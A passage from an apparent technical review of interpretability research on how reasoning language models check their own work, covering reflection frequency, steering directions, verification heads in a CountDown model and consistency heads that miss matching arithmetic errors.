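Two of the studies in the previous section found that models check more on easier problems than on harder ones. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, reflections made up a larger share of the steps on MATH500 than on the harder AIME problems for all four models. Rechecks also made up a larger share of Qwen3-8B's reflections on the easier sets. In *First Try Matters*, the eight models stated more candidate answers per trace on easy problems, and their first candidate came later on hard ones.

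Both findings are correlational, and how each study counts may explain much of them. Checks can make up a smaller share of steps even as their number rises. If a model takes 40 steps on an easy problem, including 16 reflections, and 200 steps on a hard one, including 60 reflections, the share falls from 40 to 30 per cent although the model reflected almost four times as often. Hard problems require more exploration, which adds steps of other kinds. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that proposing hypotheses becomes more common as problems get harder and chains get longer.

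*First Try Matters* counts only what comes after the first candidate answer, so it misses earlier checks and includes later restatements. If models reach their first answer later on hard problems, that alone would tend to lower the count.

A third measure shows no consistent trend with problem difficulty. Kou and colleagues counted how often "wait" appears per 1,000 tokens of finished responses. The table lists the problem sets from easiest to hardest.

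| Model | GSM8K | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, RL-Zero | 17.10 | 9.78 | 7.37 | 7.63 |
| OLMo-3 7B, Think | 3.32 | 4.33 | 4.90 | 5.22 |
| R1 distilled, Qwen 7B | 3.37 | 3.93 | 4.75 | 6.04 |

RL-Zero and Think start from the same base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. RL-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning, while Think first trained on written examples. RL-Zero uses "wait" most on the easiest problems and Think uses it least on them, so training can reverse the relation between a problem's difficulty and the use of "wait".

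If some models do check easy problems more, it may be because a check on an easy problem is less likely to reject a right answer. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that models judging other models' answers accepted right answers more often when the problem was easy, while their success at rejecting wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty.

Yu and colleagues gave a small transformer checks with fixed error rates, then trained it with reinforcement learning and measured how often it chose to check. When the checks rejected 10 per cent of correct steps, the model came to check 59.8 per cent of its steps. When they rejected 40 per cent, it stopped checking altogether. Reinforcement learning might likewise lead a large model to check more on easy problems, if its checks make fewer errors there. This is a conjecture, because the experiment varied the error rate and not the difficulty.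 Testing whether difficulty itself triggers checks would require varying it while keeping the subject and the length of the solution the same.

### Inside the model, just before "wait"

Whatever triggers checking has to affect the model's hidden state before the model writes "wait". Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, compared hidden states at the token just before "wait", often a full stop, with hidden states at the same kind of token when no reflection followed within 100 tokens. Without this matching, the comparison might only pick up the difference between a full stop and a digit.

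The researchers compared a distilled R1 with 1.5 billion parameters to Qwen2.5-1.5B, the pretrained model from which they say it derives. On MATH500 problems, the distilled model reflected in almost every response and the pretrained one in 0.6 per cent. To collect more cases from the pretrained model, they gave it the distilled model's reasoning up to the point where that model had written "wait". The pretrained model then reflected in 18.6 per cent of cases, about 30 times as often, with no change to its weights. This is evidence that the preceding text can prompt reflection and that the pretrained model already had some capacity for it. But the inserted text also carried the distilled model's style, so the experiment doesn't show whether style or content prompted the reflection.

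Zhu and colleagues reduced the hidden states from layer 15 of 28 to two dimensions and plotted them. In both models, the states before a reflection lay apart from the others. This correlation shows that the states differ before a reflection begins, but not what they represent. They might represent an error, the end of a calculation, a completed answer, a conflict between the model's first guess and its reasoned result, or high uncertainty about the next token.

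They then turned the difference into an intervention. Subtracting the average state without reflection from the average state before one gives a direction v, and at one layer they replaced each hidden state h with

h + αv(h·v)

where h·v is the sum of the products of matching entries. Taking the product of the new state with v gives

(1 + α|v|²)(h·v)

so the method rescales whatever the state already has along v. With a positive α it strengthens a tendency that is present, and with a negative α it weakens it. The table shows what this did on MATH500.

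| Model | Accuracy, unsteered (%) | Accuracy, positive α (%) | Tokens, unsteered | Tokens, positive α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled, 1.5B | 84.1 | 87.4 | 4,755 | 9,458 |
| R1 distilled, 7B | 92.7 | 93.5 | 3,585 | 8,959 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.5 | 36.9 | 1,515 | 1,836 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 56.8 | 1,294 | 2,671 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 57.7 | 1,613 | 2,887 |

A negative α shortened the two distilled models' responses by 22 and 32 per cent and lowered their accuracy by 0.9 and 1.5 points. A direction taken from science questions also worked on mathematics. This direction differed greatly from the vector for the word "wait", so it does more than promote that word.

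The direction clearly affects how the models reason, but its effect on checking in particular is less certain, because accuracy and response length measure checking only indirectly. Zhu and colleagues take the longer responses as a sign of deeper reflection. However, the ordinary models gained the most, and they may have benefited just from writing out more of their working.

### How training produces the habit

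DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in the training of R1-Zero. According to Marjanović and colleagues, the model began to reconsider what it had written, often writing "wait" or "alternatively", although it had learned only from rewards. Reports from other training runs seemed to describe similar behavior. *SRPO* (2025) counted responses with phrases such as "double check", "wait" and "another way", found that these responses gradually became more frequent, and concluded that the model had developed an ability to verify itself.

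A behaviour that becomes more frequent during reinforcement learning may have been present beforehand. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, on 500 mathematics questions and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did so more often, but its responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) notes that one attempt to reproduce R1-Zero found self-reflection at the start of training, and argues that reflection alone cannot define an "aha moment".

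In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) show why the starting model matters. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on CountDown with the same reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 per cent and Llama about 30. Before training, Qwen verified results and abandoned failed attempts much more often than Llama.

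That comparison is correlational, since the two models differ in many ways, so Gandhi and colleagues also changed Llama's behaviour directly by training it, before reinforcement learning, on worked examples that contained checks and backtracking. With the same reinforcement learning as before, it did as well as Qwen, even when every example ended in a wrong answer. When the examples had an empty chain of thought, or one padded with filler to the same length, Llama stayed at 30 to 35 per cent. When the examples showed four kinds of behaviour, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

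A simplified calculation shows how rewards can make checking more common. Suppose that a model checks its work in 2 per cent of attempts, and that attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time with a check and 40 per cent without. If each round of training makes the model imitate its successful attempts, the odds of a check grow by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 per round. The share of attempts with a check rises from 2 per cent to 13 per cent after five rounds, 54 per cent after ten and 90 per cent after fifteen. Someone who saw only the middle of this curve might think the model had suddenly discovered checking. The share would stay at zero if it started there, and it would fall if checks made success less likely.

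Kou and colleagues tracked how often many open models used the word "wait" during training. Eighteen of the models began reinforcement learning from a base model that hardly ever used the word. Their accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but only one ended up using "wait" at even a modest rate. By contrast, 13 of 14 models that also hardly ever used the word began using it when developers trained them on written reasoning traces. OLMo-3 used it at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens in its first stage of training and 4.03 times after the second, when its developers added reasoning traces to the data.

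Once a model writes "wait", reinforcement learning can make the word more or less frequent. The developers' method raised OLMo-3's rate from about 5 to more than 12 per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues ran a different method from the same starting point, and it did not raise the rate. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 examples, which taught it to write "wait" 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, its accuracy had risen from 41.0 to 77.6 per cent, and "wait" never appeared in three million tokens.

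Gandhi and colleagues found checking in an untrained Qwen2.5 model, while Kou and colleagues found almost no "wait" in the Qwen2.5 family. These findings can both be true because a model can check without writing "wait", and a count of the word would miss such checks. In CountDown, Qwen wrote that 8 × 35 is 280, "which is too high". Later in training, it dropped even such remarks and checked by trying one combination after another until it found the right one.

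Researchers often use a language model to label the behaviour itself, as Gandhi and colleagues did, but these labels can be unreliable. Kou and colleagues had a panel of experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. When weighted to represent all sentences, the experts' labels showed the share of revisions rising from 1.3 to 15.9 per cent. One language model's labels for the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0 to 12.9 per cent, while another's showed a rise, as the experts' did.

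## How do attention heads recognise that a target has been reached?

Researchers have to find a verdict in the text before they can trace it inside a model. This is hard in ordinary reasoning, where a model may approve a result in passing or continue without giving a verdict. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using the CountDown model from the first section, which writes a verdict in brackets after every attempt. They worked backwards from the words of the verdict and forwards from the target number in the prompt, looking for the parts of the model that connect the two. Most of their results concern this open-weight model, which has 3 billion parameters. They also ran shorter tests on the same model before training and on a distilled R1 with 14 billion parameters.

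### How the output became uniform

Lee and colleagues used R1-Zero's reinforcement learning recipe to train Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers with 16 attention heads each. Each problem consisted of three or four numbers and a target. The model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required tags, and neither reward depended on the verdicts.

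Early in training, the model wrote its attempts without a fixed format. In an example from *Unraveling DeepSeekR1-Zero One Step at a Time* (2025), a blog post from the same project, it divides 30 by 21, gets 1.4285714285714285, remarks that this is too large and tries something else. After enough training, it wrote each attempt on one line ending in "(this works)" or "(not 49)", with the current target in place of 49. Reinforcement learning often narrows a model's output in this way, an effect called mode collapse. This is usually a drawback, but here it let the researchers find verdicts automatically and compare hidden states at the same point in every line. Gandhi and colleagues trained the same base model on the same puzzle, but theirs eventually stopped commenting on its attempts, so the format was not inevitable.

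### Reading the verdict before it appears

The logit lens applies the model's final step to the hidden states of earlier layers, converting them into probabilities for the next token. This gives a rough idea of the word the model would write if it stopped at a given layer. Lee and colleagues averaged the results over 300 samples. The table gives the most probable token at five of the 36 layers.

| Layer | After a right result | After a wrong result |
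|---|---|---|
| 28 | "SUCCESS" (0.34) | Chinese for "does not conform" (0.23) |
| 30 | "SUCCESS" (0.28) | Chinese for "does not conform" (0.04) |
| 31 | "yes" (0.64) | "not" (0.14) |
| 33 | "this" (0.50) | "not" (0.21) |
| 36 | "this" (0.98) | "not" (0.25) |

After a correct result, the model moves from a general idea of success to the specific word its format requires. The last figure in the right-hand column is puzzlingly low, since the model always writes "not" after rejecting a result and the probability should therefore be close to 1. A blank and some single digits account for part of the remaining probability, and some of the samples may have come from another position in the text.

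The researchers then trained a probe at every layer. It consists of two vectors, W[0] for "not" and W[1] for "this", and predicts the verdict from a hidden state x as

softmax(Wx)

The probe was trained on 327,680 hidden states from the moment when the model has finished writing a result and is about to open the bracket containing its verdict. After the first few layers, the probe's accuracy was usually above 90 per cent. How good that is depends on how many attempts failed. One trace in the blog post has seven failures and one success, so a probe that always predicted "not" would be right on 87.5 per cent of its lines. Still, the hidden state evidently contains information about the verdict before the model starts to write it.

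Adding W[1] to the hidden states can make the model accept a wrong result. *Unraveling DeepSeekR1-Zero One Step at a Time* did this at layers 24 to 36, at every third opening bracket, after scaling the vector to a length of 20. With a target of 46, the model correctly computed 87 − 38 + 3 as 52, then wrote "Yes, we got it!" and gave that combination as its answer. In another case it accepted 66 when the target was 68. In a third it wrote "Indeed" after a wrong result but then tried other combinations. Adding the vector at every token after the third opening bracket instead made the model just repeat "Yes! It works!".

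These are individual examples, not a measured success rate. According to the post, W is probably little more than a mixture of synonyms for "correct" and "incorrect", and inserting the word "exactly!" would probably have had the same effect. So the steering shows that the direction influences what the model writes next, but the model may make its comparison somewhere else.

### Vectors that promote "success" and "failed"

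To find out what pushes the hidden state in the probe's direction, Lee and colleagues turned to the feed-forward blocks. In this model they are gated linear units, and the output of each is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = Σⱼ mⱼvⱼ, where mⱼ = SiLU(gateⱼ · x) × (upⱼ · x) and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training fixes the vectors v, gate and up. The current hidden state x determines only the strengths mⱼ, which set how much of each v the block adds. Each layer has 11,008 output vectors v, and the whole model has 396,288.

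From each layer, the researchers picked the 50 vectors v closest in direction to W[1] and the 50 closest to W[0]. The logit lens can also be applied to a single vector to show which tokens it makes more probable. One favourable vector in layer 29 promotes "yes" and "exactly", and one in layer 30 promotes "correctly" and "accurately". An unfavourable vector in layer 26 promotes Chinese words for "failed" and "not enough", along with the German "nicht". The favourable vectors tend to promote English tokens, and the unfavourable ones Chinese tokens. Most of the interpretable vectors are in the second half of the model.

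If these vectors alone produced the verdict, setting them to zero should stop the model from accepting correct answers. Zeroing the favourable ones did lower the probability of "this" at the last layer, but Lee and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the drop.

| Source of the figure | "this" before | "this" after | "not" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 0.98 | 0.70 | – |
| Main figure and its caption | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
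| Earlier version of the paper | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The figure of 0.54 is the best supported because it is printed in both the chart and the caption. The disagreement about "not" matters more. In the earlier version, the model is almost undecided. In the later chart, "yes" has a probability of 0.31 and "works" has 0.04, so most of the probability that "this" lost went to other words of approval. In both versions, "this" remains the most probable token, and the favourable vectors cannot be the whole explanation.

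Switching off the unfavourable vectors as well made the model fail to recognise right answers more often. This seems backwards, since those vectors promote words like "failed". Lee and colleagues explain it by the shape of SiLU, which returns a small negative number for a negative input instead of zero. Suppose that after a right result the gate product of a "failed" vector is −1 and its up product is 2. SiLU(−1) is −0.27, so the strength is −0.54, and the block adds the vector in reverse. Reversed, many of these vectors promote the opposite words. For instance, one vector in layer 27 promotes "inefficient" and "disadvantage", and its reverse promotes "successfully". A "failed" vector that is supposedly inactive can therefore still add a little to the case for success. (The strength is negative only when the up product is positive, so this need not hold for every vector.)

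### Heads that look back at the target

Only attention can carry the target to the verdict, so Lee and colleagues looked at the attention patterns at moments when the model had produced the right number, and selected every head that gave at least 10 per cent of its attention to the target in the prompt. They found 33 such heads among the 576, all at or before layer 22 except for one at layer 31. (The earlier version of the paper counted 25.)

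They call these previous-token heads, meaning heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token. Elsewhere the name often means heads that attend to the token immediately before. In the sense used here, a head could detect a match simply by looking for a copy. Take made-up numbers, with 100 earlier tokens of which one is the target, 28. If the model has just written 28, the head scores the earlier 28 at 5 and everything else at 0. The target's attention weight is then

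e⁵ / (e⁵ + 99) = 148.4 / 247.4 = 0.60

If the model has written 34 instead, nothing matches, so all the scores are 0 and the target gets a weight of only 0.01. The head's output would differ sharply between the two cases, and later layers could use that difference as a sign that the target has been reached, without any part of the model having to subtract one number from the other.

The selection does not establish that the heads work like this, because the researchers chose them at moments when the result was right. A head that attends to the target after every attempt would also have qualified. The heads could also attend to copies of the target outside the prompt, since each rejected attempt adds one to the text, as in "(not 62)". *The Role of Attention for TinyZero Countdown*, another blog post from the project, describes heads that attend to "previous occurrences" of the right answer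 in general.

### A score that connects heads to vectors

The heads lie mostly in the first half of the model and the favourable vectors mostly in the second, so Lee and colleagues suspected that the heads activate the vectors. To find the heads best placed to do this, they compared the weights directly. A head has one matrix, W_V, that turns a token's hidden state into a value, and another, W_O, that converts the value into what the head adds to the collecting token. The product W_O W_V therefore describes what the head passes on from whatever it attends to. The score is

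score(head) = (1/N) Σᵢ SiLU(gateᵢ W_O W_V) · (upᵢ W_O W_V)

where i runs over N favourable vectors. For each vector, this multiplies the head's matrix by the gate weights and by the up weights, which gives two lists of numbers. It applies SiLU to the first list, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The score is the average over all N vectors, and a high one means that the head tends to write things that switch the favourable vectors on.

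Suppose each list has only two entries, and the gate list is (2, −1) and the up list is (1, 1). SiLU turns the gate list into (1.76, −0.27), and this vector contributes 1.76 − 0.27 = 1.49. If the up list were (−1, 1), the contribution would be −1.76 − 0.27 = −2.03, and the head would tend to switch the vector off.

The calculation uses no text, and it leaves out where the head attends, what other heads add, and what the layers in between do to the hidden state. It can therefore only rank the candidates. The researchers switched heads off one at a time, in order of their scores, until the model no longer recognised any of its right answers. With N set to 200, they had to switch off three heads, numbers 10, 11 and 14 in layer 17.

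Other rankings gave longer lists.

| How the heads were ranked | Heads switched off |
|---|---|
| Score with 200 vectors | 3 |
| Score with 100 vectors | 6 |
| Score with 300 vectors | 12 |
| Score with 50 vectors | 15 |
| Attention to the target | 8 |
| Similarity to the gate and up weights | 17 |
| Similarity to the probe | 17 |

(For 100 vectors, the paper gives a count of 100 heads but names only six, so the count is probably a misprint.) Three is thus the length of the shortest list from several searches, not the size of the whole mechanism. But head 14 of layer 17 is in all seven lists, and heads 10 and 11 are in six each, which is better evidence that they matter than the shortest list alone.

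The three heads in layer 17 probably build on earlier computation, since the probe could predict the verdict well before that layer and many of the 33 heads also lie before it. They might pass on an earlier result in a form that the favourable vectors respond to. However, the probe may rely on information in the early layers that the model never uses.

### Switching the heads off

The main test used 300 problems that the model had originally solved and recognised as solved. The model wrote 100 tokens for each, and whenever a verdict was due, the researchers switched off one of these sets of components:

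- the 50 favourable vectors in each layer from 18 to 36
- the 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable vectors in each layer
- the 33 heads that attend to the target
- the three heads in layer 17
- 33 heads or three heads chosen at random, averaged over five runs.

Lee and colleagues counted an intervention as successful if the model reached the right number but failed to accept it. Switching off the 33 heads succeeded almost every time, as did switching off the three. They report no such success rate for the random sets of heads. Removing the feed-forward vectors worked less well, though removing both kinds worked better than removing only the favourable ones.

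*The Role of Attention for TinyZero Countdown* shows the model's output before and after such an intervention on one problem, where the model had to make 62 from 11, 5 and 68. For this first trial, the researcher picked 29 heads by looking at the attention maps.

| Attempt | Result the model wrote | Verdict with all heads on | Verdict with 29 heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 − 11 − 5 | 47 | not 62 | not 62 |
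| 68 − 11 + 5 | 62 | this works | not 62 − 11 + 5 |
| 68 − 11 + 5 | 62 | (already finished) | not 62 + 11 − 5 |
| 68 + 11 − 5 | 74 | (already finished) | not 62 |
| 68 + 11 + 5 | 84 | (already finished) | not 62 |

With the heads turned off, the model reached the target, 62, twice, but rejected it both times and kept searching. It could still calculate, keep to its format and copy the target into the bracket, so the loss was fairly specific. It also added extra terms after "not 62" in the two lines where the result was right, so it may still have weakly detected that "62 (not 62)" makes no sense.

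As expected, when Lee and colleagues switched off the three heads in layer 17, the activations of most of the leading favourable vectors fell to around zero or below. But switching off those vectors directly disrupted the verdict less than switching off the heads did, so the heads must also influence it in some other way.

This result does not fully establish that the heads recognise the target, because the test contained only solved problems. A model that wrote "not" after every attempt would have got a perfect score. "Not" is also much more common as a verdict, and the model may fall back on it whenever evidence of a match is missing. The heads may still carry that evidence, and the random sets guard against the possibility that any damage of the same size would have the same effect. The patching test from the first section would complete the case by copying the three heads' output from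 a right attempt into a wrong one. Steering with the probe vector does not replace this test, because it adds the direction of the verdict rather than the heads' output.

### Before training, and in a larger model

*TinyZero*, the training code that Lee and colleagues used, comes with the claim that reinforcement learning lets a 3-billion-parameter model develop self-verification "all on its own". Their tests on the base model, Qwen2.5-3B, suggest that much of the mechanism existed before this training. With five worked examples in the prompt, the base model could solve CountDown problems in the same format. Switching off the 33 heads then almost always stopped it from recognising right answers, counting the intervention's partial successes, in which the model rejects a right result but still gives it as the answer.

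*Comparing Verification of R1 and Base Models* (2025), a further post in the series, compared the weights of the relevant heads and vectors before and after training. Their directions were the same to within rounding (a cosine similarity of 1), and their lengths usually differed by less than 0.00001. The post also gave the base model finished attempts, such as 79 − 60 + 17 = 36 for a target of 36, and asked whether each was correct. It compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" with and without the 29 hand-picked heads, and concluded that the base model verifies by the same mechanism. The result fits that conclusion, but two different mechanisms that share some heads could also produce it.

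The three heads in layer 17, however, had less effect in the base model than in the trained one. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in a few heads. This is hard to reconcile with how little the weights changed, unless many tiny changes add up. The prompts could also explain the difference. The base model's prompt included five worked examples and the trained model's included none, so the base model could have drawn on more text and more heads. Running the trained model with the same five examples would separate the two explanations.

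The distilled R1 with 14 billion parameters gave a less clear-cut result. The researchers reused the small model's probe instead of training a new one. To translate it, they used 100,000 tokens to fit a linear map from the small model's token vectors to the larger model's. With the translated probe they found similar vectors, which promote words such as "success" and "equal" or "cannot" and "neither". They lowered the attention threshold from 10 to 5 per cent because the worked examples made the prompt longer, and 552 of the model's 1,920 heads passed it. The score then reduced these to 351, still 18 per cent of all heads.

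The threshold made a large difference. At 10 per cent, the intervention succeeded fully in 0.4 per cent of cases and partially in 25 per cent. At 5 per cent, it mostly led to partial success. For example, the model rejected a right result, then wrote "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." At 2.5 per cent, the intervention removed so many heads that the model often stopped following the format. The set of 351 heads was more effective than the full 552, so some of the additional heads may not help verification.

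Lee and colleagues take the recoveries as a sign of a larger verification circuit, in which other parts catch what the disabled heads miss. A simpler possibility is that the model checked again using the same heads. Lee and colleagues describe switching the heads off when a verdict is due, and if the heads came back on after the bracket, they were available when the model wrote "Wait". Keeping them off for the rest of the text would show which explanation is right. In either case, the larger model has no counterpart of similar size to the small model's three heads.

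### Tasks without a stated target

Verification is unusually easy in CountDown because the prompt contains the target number, so the model only has to detect that it has written the same number. Lee and colleagues call this context-based verification. Most questions, such as those asking for the capital of a country or the value of an integral, need what they call prior-based verification, where the answer isn't in the prompt and the model has to rely on general knowledge. They speculate that similar directions in the hidden states serve both kinds of check, but their experiments cover only the first. They also describe the heads as critical components of a circuit rather than the whole circuit.

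The later paper *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* examines two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Both solve about 95 per cent of the problems at high reasoning effort. The study finds six main patterns of reasoning and identifies self-verification as important to the outcome when the models plan strategically. This supports the importance of checking on a second puzzle and in much larger models, but the study does not test the CountDown heads.

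*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) gives a reason for caution about expecting to find a few decisive heads in other settings. It studies a model's preference among a fixed set of answers before the model states one, not verification. In an exploratory test, the outputs of some heads predicted this preference with correlations of up to 0.97. But intervening on the best predictors did not consistently have more effect than intervening on random heads, and it did not reliably change the final answer. The preference seems to be spread over many heads. Lee and colleagues' evidence for decisive heads is stronger because they confirmed their selection by ablation, but a preference that does not depend on a single number in the text may have no equivalent of the CountDown heads.

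Even in CountDown, the heads do only part of a careful check. In the example with the target 62, as in the one in the first section, the model made an arithmetic error (68 − 11 − 5 is 52, not 47) but still reached the right verdict. If the error had produced 62, a head that attends to earlier copies of the number would have found one, and the model would probably have accepted a false equation. To catch such an error, the model has to check the arithmetic or compare numbers within its solution, as consistency heads do.

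## Why do models miss errors in sums they can do?

A model may add 5 and 8 correctly every time and still accept a worked solution that gives the sum as 16. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in four open-weight models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They found that the models judge a solution largely by whether its numbers agree with each other, and that they make this comparison in earlier layers than the addition. The researchers wrote the solutions, so the models were detecting errors in someone else's work rather than verifying their own answers.

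### Judging a worked sum

In one problem, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The solution is that 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples. The prompt ends partway through a verdict on the solution, and the model has to supply the next word, such as "valid" or "invalid". The sum appears twice in the solution, first as the result of the equation and then as the final answer. The researchers made one kind of error by changing only the result and another by changing only the answer.

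A program fills in the names, objects and numbers in eight templates that word the problem differently. For each template and each kind of error, Bertolazzi and colleagues generated 6,000 pairs of prompts, one with the error and one without. A model gets credit for a pair only if both its verdicts are right, so a model that always writes "valid" scores zero and one that guesses at random scores 25 per cent.

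In a further test, they put the same wrong number in both the equation and the final answer, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." They call this a consistent error.

| Model | Only the result wrong (%) | Only the answer wrong (%) | Same wrong number in both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0 | 98.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7 | 86.4 | 12.3 |
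| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5 | 89.4 | 41.0 |

All four models always produced the right sum when they had to complete the equation themselves, so they could do the arithmetic. The correct solutions are of the same kind in all three columns, so the low scores in the last column come from accepting wrong solutions. The contrast is clearest in the mathematics model, which judges nearly every pair correctly when the two numbers differ and almost none when they agree.

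### Estimating which connections matter

A circuit is a set of connections inside a model that together produce a behaviour. Activation patching could test each connection separately, but Qwen2.5-1.5B has 84,715 of them at every token position, and each test needs its own run. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that developers use in training to find how a small change in each internal value would change the output. For a value z, the estimate is

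effect ≈ (z with the error − z without it) × ∂P/∂z

where P is the logit of "invalid" minus the logit of "valid", and the derivative is taken at the value of z without the error.

This treats the model as linear, so the estimate can be far off for a connection whose value changes a lot. Suppose that P = z², and that z is 1 without the error, where the derivative is 2. If z is 1.1 with the error, the estimated change is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, close to the true change of 0.21. If z is 3 with the error, the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, but the true change is 8. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) checked a similar approximation against real patching in 13 models. It measured how well each method predicted which arithmetic problems a model would get right, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.74, which is good but imperfect agreement.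 The study tested this for solving sums rather than judging them.

For each template, Bertolazzi and colleagues ranked the connections by the size of their estimated effect, using 5,000 pairs. They started with the top 100 and added more, 20 at a time, until the circuit behaved like the whole model on the other 1,000 pairs. Their measure of this is

faithfulness = average of (logit difference in the circuit / logit difference in the full model) × 100

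If the full model scores "invalid" 4 points higher than "valid" and the circuit scores it 3.2 points higher, faithfulness is 80 per cent. The search for each circuit stopped when faithfulness was between 99 and 101 per cent. Each circuit needed about 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1 per cent of the model's total.

Each template had its own circuit, and some of the circuit's connections might reflect only that template's wording. The researchers therefore counted how many of the eight circuits contained each connection and kept those above a threshold. For a wrong result in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 245 connections found in at least five circuits were enough to bring average faithfulness to about 100 per cent. For a wrong answer, the 53 connections found in all eight circuits were almost perfectly faithful on their own.

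Forty-nine of these 53 connections also belong to the circuit for a wrong result. The next table shows how much of the behaviour the shared connections reproduce alone.

| Model | Shared connections | Share of the smaller circuit | Faithfulness, wrong result (%) | Faithfulness, wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49 | 0.92 | 78.6 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20 | 0.91 | 47.1 | 46.9 |
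| Llama-3.2-3B | 83 | 0.75 | 74.3 | 74.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 235 | 0.91 | 73.0 | 72.0 |

Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that a single circuit detects both kinds of error. Their conclusion fits three of the models fairly well. In the mathematics model, the shared connections recover less than half of the logit difference, probably because there are only 20 of them.

High faithfulness also has a limited meaning here, because the researchers built the circuits only from pairs that the model had judged correctly. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) points out that a circuit can perform a task properly and still leave out whatever makes the full model go wrong. To explain missed errors, Bertolazzi and colleagues had to look at what the parts of the circuit do when the error is consistent.

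### What consistency heads compare

Most of the important connections are in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer. Several lead to attention heads that attend from the answer back to the result. The paper's main example is head 2 in layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. This model processes numbers one digit at a time, so 13 is a "1" followed by a "3". The researchers averaged the head's attention between matching positions over 5,000 prompts of each type.

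| Solution | Attention between first digits | Attention between second digits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13, Jane has 13 | high | high |
| 5 + 8 = 16, Jane has 13 | high | low |
| 5 + 8 = 13, Jane has 16 | high | low |
| 5 + 8 = 16, Jane has 16 | high | high |

The first digits always match because every sum and every planted error lies between 10 and 19, so only a difference between the second digits can reveal a mistake. In the last row, the second digits are both 6, so the head's attention looks the same as for the correct solution in the first row. Bertolazzi and colleagues call heads with this pattern consistency heads. They found several in each model, along with others that attend more strongly when the numbers differ.

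This resembles the way the heads in the CountDown model seem to detect that a result equals the target, since both kinds of head attend to an earlier copy of a number. In CountDown that copy is in the question, so a match is evidence of success provided that the arithmetic is right. But in the worked sum both numbers come from the solution, and the second normally just repeats the first. A match there can only rule out a copying error, and is no evidence that 5 + 8 is 16.

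### Making the heads signal a mismatch

To test whether these heads affect the verdict, the researchers ran each model on solutions with a consistent error, such as 16 and 16. They replaced the consistency heads' attention pattern with the pattern from a solution where only the result was wrong, such as 16 and 13. They patched six heads this way in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, five in Phi-3-Mini and two in the mathematics model, and the same number of randomly chosen heads for comparison. Patching the consistency heads made all four models much better at detecting consistent errors.

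However, the researchers strengthened the patch by multiplying the copied attention weights by a factor of 3.1 to 3.4, depending on the model. A token's weights then summed to more than 3 instead of 1, which never happens in ordinary use. The experiment shows that an exaggerated mismatch signal can make the model write "invalid". It is less clear how much the heads contribute at their natural strength.

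The patch also gives the model no information about the sum. It makes 16 and 16 look like two different numbers, and would presumably make the model reject a correct solution too. The heads can therefore control the verdict without doing any arithmetic, as one would expect if the model misses consistent errors because it relies on these heads.

### The sum arrives too late

Bertolazzi and colleagues argue that models miss these errors because they compute the sum too late to use it in checking. To find the circuits that do the addition, they cut the solution off at the equals sign and compared prompts with different numbers, such as 5 + 8 and 3 + 9. These circuits lie mostly in the higher layers, while the consistency heads lie in the lower and middle layers (layers 12 and 13 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B).

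The order matters because information cannot move from later layers to earlier ones within a single pass. If the model doesn't compute the result, 13, until layer 22, attention heads at later tokens can use it from layer 23 onwards, but those in layers 12 and 13 can't.

The researchers also trained probes to predict the correct sum from hidden states, using solutions with consistent errors. For each layer and token position, they trained on 4,000 hidden states and tested on 800 more. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probes could predict the sum only from the higher layers. Phi-3-Mini already had some information about the sum in its middle layers and was the best of the four models at detecting consistent errors, which fits the explanation. But a caption in the paper reports moderate accuracy in the middle layers of the mathematics model too, and that model was the worst at detecting consistent errors,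 so it may not use the information that the probes found.

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) found a related gap when models do the calculation themselves. On additions of three-digit numbers, probes could recover both the model's output and the correct answer from the hidden states, whether or not the two agreed. Small classifiers trained on these states predicted whether the model's answer was right with over 90 per cent accuracy. The probes also worked on chains of thought for GSM8K problems that need only addition. Using them to choose which steps the model should redo raised accuracy, with little harm to steps that were already right.

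### Moving the sum to an earlier layer

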